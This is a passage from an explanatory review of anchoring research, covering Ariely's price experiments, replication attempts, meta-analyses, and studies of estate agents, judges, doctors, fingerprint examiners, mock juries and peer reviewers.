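The anchoring index is less striking than those ratios. If the lowest digits averaged about 10 and the highest about 90, the anchors were $80 apart, and the index is roughly 0.49 for the keyboard, 0.14 for the chocolates and 0.27 on average. That average is lower than the index for the stairs, even though this is the experiment that made anchored prices famous.

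The students agreed much more on how to rank the products than on their prices. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this combination with an example. A shopper whose digits are 25 might consider anything from $5 to $30 acceptable for the ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 acceptable for the rare one. If the shopper agrees to buy the ordinary wine for $25, they will want to be consistent and value the rare wine at more than $25. The later answers follow sensibly from a first answer that is partly arbitrary. Someone who saw only the later answers might think the shopper had firm preferences all along.

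Students could have been trying to guess the keyboard's market price, so Ariely and colleagues turned to annoying noises, which have no market price. In one experiment, 132 people heard a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. Some considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then named the smallest payment they would accept for screams of various lengths. The averages were about 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one, for an index of 0.49. Everyone knew what the noise was like, and the two groups' averages did not converge over nine rounds of hearing it.

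An auction didn't remove the effect of the anchor either. With anchors of 10 cents and $1, students who bid against each other asked for an average of 43 cents and $1.30, which gives an index of about 0.97. In most groups, the bids moved closer together from round to round, but the price they converged on depended on the anchor the group had seen.

The anchor may not have changed how much people disliked the noise. In another experiment, 90 students used the first three digits of their social security number as a price. Those with numbers above the median asked for an average of $5.76 to hear the noise, and those below it asked for $3.55. At the end, the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and the anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. A student could apparently have a steady view of how unpleasant the noise was without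 knowing how much money to ask for. So at least part of what looks like an unstable preference may come from people having no fixed way to turn their preference into a number.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried to repeat the experiment on consumer goods and found almost no anchoring. Their participants, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, generated a random number on a computer and copied it down as a price. When 78 of them stated what they would be willing to pay (WTP) for six goods, the correlations with the random numbers were all close to zero. When another 79 stated what they would be willing to accept (WTA) to sell such goods, only one correlation in six was statistically significant. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring for lotteries.

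In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2013) report new evidence that casts doubt on the experiments with unpleasant experiences. They also urge caution about first findings in general, because the chance that a significant result is false depends on more than the significance level. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and detect a true effect 80% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, they will find 80 true effects and get 45 false positives from the other 900 hypotheses, so only 64% of the 125 significant results are true. If an independent team repeats those 125 experiments with the same methods, about 64 true effects and 2 false positives will be significant again, so about 97% of the replicated results are true.

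By that standard, the result for consumer goods is better supported than the result for noises. Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment on goods, varying several features that might have explained the failure in Los Angeles. They compared social security numbers with numbers drawn from a deck of cards, students in class with students recruited by email, and sessions presented as a lesson in market research with sessions openly described as an experiment. None of these made a detectable difference. In all of their experiments, prices rose by 19 to 26 cents for each dollar increase in the anchor.

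Yoon and colleagues then pooled their first two experiments with those of Ariely, Fudenberg and a Swedish team. On average, a one-dollar rise in the anchor raised the price people would pay by about 23 cents. We should therefore expect a shopper who considers $70 to offer about $11.50 more than one who considers $20. The Los Angeles experiment remained an outlier, with an effect close to zero. Yoon and colleagues found no sign that selective publication had produced the overall effect. Anchoring does seem to affect prices, but less than the original experiment suggested, and the effect can disappear for reasons nobody has identified.

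### Why the effect on prices is smaller

A rise of 23 cents per dollar corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.23, which is lower than the indices for the Mississippi, births, the stairs and the sums. On a simple reading, anchors shift people's answers more when a right answer exists, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for matters of preference. But the experiments on prices differ from most experiments on facts in other ways that could reduce anchoring.

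One difference is the range of the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman chose anchors that bracketed most people's unaided guesses about the river, while two random digits can produce any price up to $99. In Yoon and colleagues' first experiment, $25 exceeded what 91% of participants would pay for the chocolates, and $75 exceeded what 99% would pay, so there was little reason for the two prices to have different effects. For the keyboard, the same prices exceeded what 24% and 91% would pay. Across the pooled experiments, anchors had more effect on products like the keyboard, for which they covered more of the range of prices people would pay.

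This can't be the whole explanation. In their third experiment, Yoon and colleagues chose low, middle and high anchors for each product to match what earlier participants would pay. The effect was 26 cents per dollar, only slightly higher than before.

The anchors in the experiments on prices were also openly random. People may see a hint in a question about whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles, but nobody should think that their social security number reveals the value of a mouse. Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment on factual questions in which numbers from receipts in people's wallets had less effect than numbers built into the question. The wheel of fortune is a fairer comparison for prices, since it also looked random. Its index was 0.36, which is still above 0.23, but one question about the United Nations is weak evidence for a general claim. Comparing social security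 numbers with numbered cards doesn't settle the matter, because both are plainly random.

Real money may also reduce anchoring, since people who could lose by naming the wrong price have a reason to think about what they want. Yoon and colleagues list several studies in which incentives reduced anchoring, but Cheek and colleagues cite one in which payment for accuracy made no difference. The lottery results fit the studies that found a reduction. Chapman and Johnson found strong anchoring when people priced a hypothetical lottery, and Fudenberg and colleagues found none in an experiment where the students' answers had consequences. But when Ariely and colleagues made the noises ten times as long and the payments ten times as large, the prices people named still rose with their social security numbers.

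Familiarity is the most interesting possible reason because it concerns what the buyer has in mind before the anchor appears. Most people have bought chocolates, but few have been paid to listen to a scream. The index was about 0.49 in the first noise experiment and roughly half that for goods, as we would expect if anchors have less influence on people who already have a price in mind. The evidence from noises is contested, however, so this comparison is only weak support for that explanation.

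Yoon and colleagues tested familiarity by asking some participants, before they saw the anchors, what they had paid for the same or similar products. This didn't detectably reduce the effect of the anchors. But someone who remembers buying one vacuum cleaner may not know what vacuum cleaners generally cost. The prices people recalled also varied widely, with an average of about $57 and a standard deviation of roughly $40 in two of the three anchor groups.

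Toilet paper is a better example of a familiar product. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, it was the only one of 21 items for which anchors did not significantly change students' estimates, although with so many items, one might miss the significance threshold by chance. The students estimated what the products cost, not what they would pay. So even if familiarity explains the result, it concerns knowledge of a fact and doesn't show that a ready answer also protects preferences from anchors.

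None of these experiments uses the same anchors and stakes to compare a fact and a preference about which people are equally unsure. Researchers could test this fairly by asking people both what a keyboard costs in the shops and what they would pay for it, and recording how wide a range they consider reasonable for each. Without such a test, the lower figure for prices is weak evidence that preferences are harder to move. It is better evidence that preferences are not much easier to move, because if they were, the random anchors, real money and familiar goods would have to be hiding a large difference.

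### Judging options together or apart

Context can also change a judgment when there is no anchor. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee described cases in which people prefer one option when they see both side by side, but rate the other more highly when each person sees only one. Ariely and colleagues describe an example from later work by Hsee, Loewenstein and others. One political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People viewed the first candidate more favourably when each person assessed only one, but preferred the second when they compared the two.

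The proposed explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. Most people know that a conviction for drink-driving is bad without comparing candidates, but they don't know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for one district. Without a comparison, the number has little influence, so they judge mainly by the conviction. Once they see 1,000 next to 5,000, they can tell that the difference is large, and it outweighs the conviction.

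This is closer to the hypothesis than most of the anchoring experiments, because the explanation depends on whether people have a standard for each quality. But everyone who assessed the second candidate was told exactly how many jobs to expect. They had the fact but lacked a sense of how good the number was, much as Germans in 2001 could read a price in euros without sensing whether it was high.

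Some of the change may still be a reasonable response to new information, since seeing a rival who would bring 5,000 jobs tells voters something about what is possible. The side-by-side judgment also isn't necessarily better, because making the difference in jobs easy to see could lead people to give it too much weight. If the explanation is right, telling people how many jobs a typical candidate brings should reduce the reversal without showing them a rival, because it would give them the standard they lack. Their separate ratings should then move towards the choice they make when they see both candidates.

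## What the pooled anchoring studies show

Experiments on facts and on prices differ in their anchors, stakes and participants, so comparing one experiment of each kind proves little. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and tests whether the effect is larger in those with a particular feature. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (*Management Science*) combines 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one.

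The average effect in those comparisons is Hedges' *g* of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' *g* is the difference between the two groups' average estimates, divided by the standard deviation *s* of estimates within the groups:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

*J* is a correction for small samples, about 0.98 for 40 people. In the staircase experiment, the standard deviation was a little over 7 stairs, so a *g* of 0.825 would put the two groups about 6 stairs apart. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher estimate than one from the low-anchor group 72% of the time, compared with 50% if the anchor had no effect.

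This average remains large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But about 94% of the variation between results comes from something other than sampling chance, so the next experiment could easily find an effect very different from 0.825. Schley and Weingarten report smaller or no effects when the anchor is a random number, when it measures something else (such as a height before a question about a width), or when people see it only incidentally. Effects are also smaller in studies that pay for good answers or try to counteract anchoring.

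### Prices compared with everything else

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept to part with it. Their measure was the correlation *r* between the anchor and the price, which averaged 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. For two groups of equal size, we can convert one measure into the other:

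$$r = \frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2 + 4}} \qquad\qquad g = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

| Studies | *r* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| All high-against-low comparisons (Schley and Weingarten) | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| All prices (Li and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Prices, openly random anchor | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Prices, anchor given without explanation | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Prices, anchor with some relevance to the item | 0.42 | 0.91 |

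Anchoring looks about a third weaker for prices than in general. However, when the anchor was relevant to the item, such as a price another person had supposedly paid, the effect on prices was at least as large as the general average. Only ten studies used such anchors, and the interval for their effect runs from about 0.69 to 1.14 in units of *g*. Still, the pattern suggests that the average for prices is low partly because 23 of the 53 studies used openly random anchors, such as social security numbers. Relevant anchors also still had a larger effect when Li and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies.

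Incentives are a less convincing explanation. The average correlation was 0.31 in studies without incentives and 0.16 in those where every participant had one, but the difference disappeared once Li and colleagues controlled for the anchors and other features. A preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, also found that incentives had little or no effect. This experiment is stronger evidence than the reduction in Schley and Weingarten's pool, because the studies there that paid participants may have differed from the rest in other ways.

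The comparison in the table is loose for two more reasons. Schley and Weingarten cite work on prices, including the experiment with social security numbers, so the general average probably includes prices as well as facts. The spread of the anchors also affects the figures. Two random digits produce anchors spread evenly from 0 to 99, with a standard deviation of about 29, while using only 10 and 90 gives a standard deviation of 40. If shoppers respond to each dollar of the anchor in the same way, a correlation of 0.21 in the first design becomes 0.28 in the second, and *g* rises from 0.42 to 0.58. This difference in design alone would close about 40% of the gap between random-anchor prices and the general average.

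### Facts that few people know

In anchoring experiments, the truth is usually well defined but participants are very uncertain of it, because researchers ask questions with definite answers that few people know. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) gives the length of the Rio Grande (1,885 miles) and the number of babies born each day in the United States (10,267) as two common examples. Researchers don't ask about facts everyone knows, such as the number of days in a week, because participants would simply give the answer and the anchor would have no effect.

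This selection can reverse a comparison between facts and preferences. If people in the precision-weighted model treat every anchor as a measurement with a spread of 40, someone whose own spread is 40 on an obscure fact gives the anchor a weight of 0.50. The same person might have a spread of 5 on a familiar fact and 20 when pricing a keyboard, which give weights of 0.015 and 0.20. An experimenter who asks only about obscure facts will conclude that anchors move factual estimates more than prices. But with nine familiar facts for every obscure one, the average weight for facts would be 0.06, and prices would look more than three times as easy to move.

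We can't tell from either average whether having a right answer matters in itself, because people are not equally unsure about the facts and the prices. A group that answers without seeing an anchor, like Jacowitz and Kahneman's calibration group, would show roughly how unsure they are. But many anchoring studies have no such group, and a meta-analysis that compares high anchors with low ones doesn't need one.

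The selection also makes the pooled studies poorly suited to measuring the effect of knowledge. If almost all participants in almost every study are guessing, participants' knowledge varies too little between studies to show how much it matters.

### Do people who know more anchor less?

The abstract of an earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's *50 Years of Anchoring* lists knowledge among the factors associated with weaker anchoring. The published abstract doesn't mention knowledge. The omission may only reflect a decision to report the experiment with 1,968 people separately, since greater subjective knowledge also predicted smaller anchoring effects in that experiment.

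Subjective knowledge is how much people think they know, so this result fits the precision-weighted model. But participants had their knowledge before the experiment, so those who felt knowledgeable may have differed in other ways. Smith and colleagues' study is better evidence that knowledge causes the reduction, because the researchers supplied the information.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found that extreme anchors and cognitive load (a second demand on people's attention) increased the effect, while anchors that carried less information about the answer reduced it. The paper concludes that these results best fit insufficient adjustment and accounts in which noisier judgments are easier to anchor, and fit selective accessibility less well. But if insufficient adjustment explains the effect of load, deadlines should also increase anchoring, since both should cut adjustment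 short. Deadlines made no detectable difference in the four studies by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues. Perhaps load works by making judgments noisier, but the pooled evidence doesn't single out one theory.

In the doctoral dissertation *The Anchoring Effect*, Townson (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about knowledge. Townson combined 84 effects from 9,813 people and found an average correlation of 0.40. The average was 0.50 in the 14 studies of experts, such as judges passing sentence and estate agents valuing houses, and 0.38 in the 50 studies of amateurs. Townson concludes that expertise makes anchoring worse, perhaps because experts have more knowledge for an anchor to bring to mind, as selective accessibility would suggest.

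One study of health risks strongly influences that result. It supplied about a quarter of all the experts and had a correlation of 0.73. Without it, the average for experts falls from 0.50 to 0.43, which still leaves a gap between experts and amateurs. The legal studies, which don't include it, show a similar gap, with 0.44 for experts and 0.36 for amateurs.

But the experts and the amateurs mostly did different tasks. In the house-price studies that Townson includes, both groups did the same task, and the correlations were slightly lower for estate agents (0.60 and 0.52) than for amateurs (0.64 and 0.60). An earlier meta-analysis of negotiations, Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, found that anchors affected experienced negotiators less than novices. Townson objects that Orr and Guthrie report no statistical test of the difference, which could be due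 to chance.

A more basic problem is that *r* and *g* compare the effect of an anchor with the spread of people's answers, and experts tend to give similar answers. Suppose novices and experts value a used car after seeing an anchor of $2,000 or $12,000:

| | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Standard deviation | *g* | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | $5,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
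| Experts | $6,600 | $7,400 | $1,000 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The anchor moved the novices five times as far, yet *g* is the same. An expert group could have a larger *g* while moving only a fraction as far in dollars, so Townson's figures don't show that experts' valuations or sentences move further than amateurs'. The figures show that experts are still subject to anchoring, and that an anchor can account for a large share of the differences between their answers.

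Expertise is also different from the kind of knowledge that Smith and colleagues studied. An estate agent knows how to value houses but has never seen the right price for the particular house being valued. A judge knows the law but may still be unsure whether an offence deserves two years or three.

### No stable trait

If some people are more suggestible than others, differences between people, rather than between questions, might explain unstable judgments. Röseler, Weber and colleagues tested whether people who anchor strongly on one question also do so on others, using data from 41 studies with 9,825 participants. They scored susceptibility in several ways. One score divides the distance from the anchor to the estimate by the distance from the anchor to the truth, so a lower score means more anchoring. If the true value is 5 and the anchor is 6, an answer of 5.1 scores 0.9 and an answer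 of 5.6 scores 0.4.

Scores on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.13. At that level, a test of six questions, the typical number in these studies, would have a reliability of about 0.46, and it would take 28 questions to reach 0.8. In most of the few studies with high correlations, the scores reflected whether people gave large or small numbers in general rather than how easily they were swayed.

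An anchor can reliably shift a whole group even if the same individuals don't always move the most, so this doesn't cast doubt on the average effect of anchors. It does weaken studies that correlate anchoring with intelligence or personality. If the true correlation between a trait and susceptibility to anchoring were 0.40, a study using a six-question susceptibility test would be expected to find about 0.27, even with a perfect measure of the trait, and a small study could easily miss a correlation of that size.

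We would expect this low consistency if anchoring depends mainly on what a person knows about each question, since someone who knows about rivers may know nothing about births. We would also expect it if everyone were about equally susceptible, or if susceptibility changed from minute to minute. We can't tell these explanations apart without repeated judgments, and Townson notes that most anchoring experiments collect only one.

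### The other three meanings

The pooled studies so far mostly concern unknown facts, and for these they support a link between feeling ignorant and being easily swayed by an anchor. They provide less evidence about the other meanings of "poorly defined".

For matters of preference, the most useful comparison is between buyers and sellers. Li and colleagues expected sellers to anchor less, because a seller can look to the market price, which is a fact, while a buyer must decide what the item is worth to them. The average correlations were 0.27 for buying and 0.25 for selling. The gap widened after they adjusted for other features of the studies, but it was not significant at the 5% level in any of their five main analyses. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because buyers know market prices too.

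Townson's comparison of response types comes closest to testing unfixed scales. The average correlation was 0.41 for percentages, 0.40 for other numbers, 0.40 for sums of money and 0.39 for rating scales. If anchors had more power over scales without fixed points, we might expect a higher correlation for money. But only three studies used rating scales, and the sums of money could include both house prices, which have a market to refer to, and damages for pain, which don't. Correlations also understate how far anchors move answers that vary widely, just as they overstate the movement among experts. When dollar awards vary wildly from person to person, an anchor has to move them a long way to produce a correlation of 0.40.

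Studies of questions with disputed criteria are the hardest to find in this literature. Neither Townson nor Li and colleagues recorded whether competent people would disagree about what a question was asking. The legal studies come closest, since people who agree on the facts of a crime can still disagree about what punishment is fair. The average correlation in the legal studies was 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 across all studies. This gives no sign that anchors have an especially strong effect when the standard is open to dispute, but the legal studies also differ from trivia questions in their anchors, response scales and participants' knowledge.

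## Experiments on professionals

Experiments on professionals can change only an irrelevant detail of a case, whereas most of the pooled studies compare experts on one task with amateurs on another. The experiments also cover questions that differ in how well defined the answer is. For example, a scan can show whether a patient has a blood clot, but no comparable test can determine the right sentence for a theft.

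### Numbers seen before a judgment

In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) let estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, inspect a house that was for sale. They gave each agent a packet of information about it, with the listing price raised or lowered by up to 12%. The 21 agents in the first experiment valued the house at $67,811 on average when the listing price was $65,900, and at $75,190 when it was $83,900. Their average valuation therefore rose by $7,379 for an $18,000 increase in listing price, an anchoring index of 0.41. The index for business students who valued the same house was 0.48, so expertise did little to reduce anchoring, even when the effect is measured in dollars.

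But a listing price is some evidence of a house's value, because sellers know things about their houses that a visitor can't see, and they rarely ask for a sum unrelated to what buyers will pay. An agent who gives it some weight may be reasoning well. Only a minority of the agents mentioned relying on it, which suggests that they weren't using it deliberately. However, people are poor at reporting what has influenced them, as the students in Wilson and colleagues' experiment showed, so their answers don't tell us how much weight would have been reasonable.

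Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) avoided this objection in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* by using numbers that carried no information. They gave 52 German jurists the file of a woman who had repeatedly shoplifted. Each jurist set the prosecutor's demand, in months, by throwing a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The jurists first said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than the demand and then chose a sentence. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, for an index of 0.42.

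In another of their experiments, 42 jurists imagined that a journalist had phoned to ask whether the sentence in a rape case would be above or below a given number, which was one year for some jurists and three years for others. In a third experiment, 39 jurists learned that the prosecutor's demand had been chosen at random. In both experiments, the numbers influenced the jurists' sentences, but the samples were small. A later meta-analysis, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), estimated the effect of the dice at 0.80 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.4.

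Doctors' estimates shifted about as much on a question of fact. For *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) mailed a written case to family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and shortness of breath, who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Each doctor first said whether the chance of an embolism was above or below an anchor of either 1% or 90%, and then estimated it. The average estimate was 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one.

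| Professionals | Judgment | Anchors | Average answers | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents | Value of a house | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,811 and $75,190 | 0.41 |
| Jurists, after a journalist's question | Sentence for rape | 12 and 36 months | 25 and 33 months | 0.33 |
| Jurists, after throwing dice | Sentence for shoplifting | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 0.42 |
| Doctors | Chance of an embolism | 1% and 90% | 23% and 53% | 0.34 |

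Anchors did not affect criminal sentences noticeably more than the other judgments, as they should have if anchors worked best where no right answer exists. The comparison is only rough, because the doctors' anchors covered nearly the whole scale while the listing prices were close together, and widely spaced anchors tend to lower the index. Brewer and colleagues also made the doctors' case hard by including findings both for and against an embolism. The question was well defined, but the doctors were very unsure of the answer, and that uncertainty would be enough to produce a large effect in the precision-weighted model.

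Half of the doctors received a survey that said a patient advocacy group would review their answers and required them to justify those answers in writing. Their estimates were 21% and 54%, compared with 24% and 53% for the rest. Feeling accountable evidently didn't help, although far fewer doctors returned this version of the survey.

The anchors did not detectably change what the doctors would do next. Of the 174 doctors whose choices the researchers scored, 14 would wait, 112 would order tests, and 48 would treat the patient or send her to hospital. Doctors who gave higher estimates tended to choose more aggressive care, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation between the anchor and the estimates was 0.51, so if the inflated estimates had affected treatment in the usual way, the anchor and the treatment should have correlated at about 0.51 × 0.33, or 0.17. The actual correlation was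 −0.01, with a margin of error of about ±0.15.

Doctors who suspect an embolism may order a scan whether they put the chance at 23% or 53%. This familiar rule of practice could keep their decisions steady even when their estimates change. But a three-step score can also miss small changes when most doctors choose the middle step. Brewer and colleagues prefer another explanation, that two opposite effects of the anchor cancel out.

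### Anchors in legal decisions

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 anchoring effects from 29 studies of 2,177 legal professionals and 6,372 laypeople. They measured the effects with Cohen's *d*, which is almost the same as Hedges' *g*. They kept comparisons between an anchored group and a control group separate from comparisons between a high and a low anchor.

| Studies | *d* against a control group | *d* for high against low anchor |
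|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Response scale with no upper limit | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| Response scale with an upper limit | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Bystranowski and colleagues found that legal professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both comparisons, but neither difference was statistically significant, and they counted 244 law students as professionals. Townson, by contrast, found a larger effect for experts in legal studies. Legal training doesn't seem to make people immune to anchoring, but we can't tell from these data whether it reduces anchoring a little.

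Bystranowski and colleagues expected weaker anchoring on scales with an upper limit, such as a prison term within a range set by law. Anchoring was weaker on these scales when they compared high anchors with low ones, but stronger when they compared anchors with a control group, and neither difference was significant. An upper limit doesn't fix the points below it, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear against the idea that unfixed response scales cause instability. A judge may know that the maximum for an offence is ten years and still have no settled idea of what separates a two-year case from a three-year one. Some limits also act as anchors. Telling people about a cap on damages moved awards towards the cap by 0.99 standard deviations on average, although that figure comes from only five effects.

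A better test would give people examples that show what different points on the scale mean. The meta-analysis doesn't make that comparison.

### Case information and fingerprints

Irrelevant details can also be facts about the case, such as a confession, which is relevant to whether the suspect is guilty but doesn't change the ridges on a fingerprint. In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave six experienced fingerprint examiners eight pairs of prints each. The examiners didn't know that they had judged the same pairs years earlier in real cases. For half of the pairs, the researchers added information that suggested the opposite of the earlier verdict, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime.

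The examiners reversed 4 of the 24 verdicts when they had misleading information and 2 of the 24 when they had none. Four of the six examiners changed at least one verdict, which is worrying in a field that presents its matches as certain. But the experiment is weak evidence that the information caused the reversals, because chance could easily produce a difference between four and two.

Dror and Charlton chose difficult prints for half of the pairs, but four reversals are too few to show much about whether misleading information works mainly when the prints are unclear. Even the most lopsided result, with all four reversals on difficult pairs, would occur about 5% of the time if difficulty made no difference. A clear answer would need many more examiners.

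Whether two fingerprints come from the same finger has a definite answer, but people may dispute how much matching detail an examiner should require before declaring a match. A smudged print makes the answer harder to determine and also leaves more room for that dispute. A finding that judgments of difficult prints are less stable would therefore not show whether the cause was the difficulty of determining the answer or disagreement about the standard.

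### Shared outrage and erratic awards

Jurors aren't professionals, but when they set punitive damages they are doing a professional's task. *Punitive Damages*, a book on later experiments with more than 600 mock juries, describes two identical Alabama lawsuits against the carmaker BMW, both heard by the same judge. One plaintiff won $4 million in punitive damages and the other won none.

The experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, which compared punishment ratings with dollar awards, suggests that such verdicts have a cause other than the lack of a shared standard for how bad the company's conduct was. A companion article in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives the details. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury and had already received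 $200,000 in compensation. One group rated punishment from 0 to 6, a second set dollar amounts, and a third rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, also from 0 to 6.

People with very different backgrounds agreed on punishment. Across the 28 versions of the cases, the average ratings of men and women correlated at 0.97, as did those of black and white participants, and the ratings of different income groups correlated at about 0.99. The judgments of simulated twelve-person juries correlated at 0.89 for punishment and 0.87 for outrage, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. In one case against a large company, the median award was $2 million, but 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

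Sunstein and colleagues explain the disagreement with an idea from experiments on perception. Suppose two people rate the loudness of noises with any numbers they like. One gives a noise 200 and the other gives it 10. When a louder noise follows, the first person may say 500 and the second 25. Both judge the new noise to be two and a half times as loud, but their numbers are far apart because they chose different starting points. An experimenter can remove most of this disagreement by fixing a reference value, called a modulus, for one noise, but jurors who set punitive damages have no modulus.

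If this is right, the 0-to-6 ratings should be a better guide to what the community wants than the dollar awards are. To test this, Sunstein and colleagues defined the community's view of a case as the median dollar award among everyone who judged it, then tried to predict that median from simulated juries of twelve. Some juries set dollar awards directly, while others rated punishment, and a formula fitted to the whole sample converted their ratings into dollars. The punishment juries came closer to the median in 25 of the 28 cases. In the median case, the dollar juries' error was 2.18 times as large.

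That is good evidence that the response scale caused most of the disagreement, because the cases stayed the same and the participants came from one population. It also shows that erratic answers alone aren't enough to show that a standard is missing, since someone who saw only the awards might have concluded that people had no common view of corporate misconduct.

Two statistical effects weaken the contrast. By the standard formula for averages, a correlation of 0.89 between panels of twelve corresponds to only about 0.40 between two people, so "shared outrage" still allows for large personal differences. A few enormous awards can also lower the correlation between dollar awards even when people broadly agree on how to rank the cases. Sunstein and colleagues accept that awards become fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, but reply that companies have to pay in dollars.

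Part of the spread in dollar awards may also come from disagreement about how much more a large company should pay to feel the same punishment. Reasonable people can disagree about that, and jurors have to decide it when they set an award but not when they rate punishment on a scale. Awards averaged about $1,010,000 against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, although company size had no significant effect on outrage or punishment ratings.

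The cases all concerned dangerous products, and opinions may differ more over discrimination or environmental damage. Exxon paid for the study while it was contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers say that Exxon bears no responsibility for their analysis.

Discussion among jurors doesn't solve the problem. In a later study of more than 500 mock juries, Kahneman and colleagues found that deliberation made large awards much larger and small ones smaller.

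The original experiment didn't vary an anchor, but Sunstein and colleagues suspect that jurors without a modulus will anchor on any available number. They note that their participants found setting dollar amounts the hardest part of the task, and that people tend to anchor more when they are less confident.

Some evidence from injury cases supports them. According to Bystranowski and colleagues, Chapman and Bornstein (1996) found that a higher demand from the injured person raised the damages without changing how severe people thought the injury was. If so, the demand changed how people expressed their view of the injury in dollars, but not the view itself. But each comparison between demands had fewer than 15 participants, so the experiment needs a larger replication.

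Context also affected ratings on the 0-to-6 scale. Each participant judged one case alone before seeing the other nine, and cases received ratings closer to the middle of the scale when judged alone. Sunstein and colleagues consider this effect much smaller than the problem with dollars.

### Peer reviewers who did not move

Two randomised trials in computer science tested whether paper reviewers could be swayed and found no effect. If disputed criteria made people easy to sway, reviewers should be among the most easily swayed, because scientific merit is such a criterion.

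In many conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then change their scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether the first score anchors the second. They recruited 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to review an invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products online. Half saw an animated graph in which the tool raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which showed a rise only to 2.23. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their scores.

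The fault gave reviewers no reason to penalise the authors, and everyone had now seen the same paper. Any remaining difference between the groups' scores would therefore suggest that the earlier scores had kept the revised ones lower than they would otherwise have been.

| Average score | Before correction | After correction | Saw the correct graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, from 1 to 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
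| Evaluation, from 1 to 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the correct graph from the start. For the overall score, however, the trial would probably have missed an effect of anchoring even if no reviewer had revised anything. The frozen graph had lowered the average by only about half a point, so anchoring could not have produced a larger difference than that. Because the scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected, a test on the averages needed a true difference of about 0.7 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

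The evaluation score, which covers how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, is more informative. Counting ties as half, a randomly chosen reviewer from the control group gave a higher score than one from the other group 64% of the time before the correction and 49% of the time after it. The 95% interval for the second figure is 38% to 59%, so it is unlikely that reviewers did not adjust their scores at all, but moderate anchoring remains possible.

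Reviewers who reported low confidence may have anchored more. Their average overall score was 5.62 after revision and 6.15 in the control group, while among confident reviewers both averages were 6.00. The precision-weighted model predicts this pattern, but each group had only 13 unconfident reviewers, and Liu and colleagues treat the result as a lead for future work.

The other trial was much larger. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak pulls a discussion towards their opinion. They used 1,544 submissions to ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and tried to select papers whose acceptance was uncertain. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for 789 they asked the least favourable. They later asked the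 reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that both groups of discussions would include the same kinds of reviewers.

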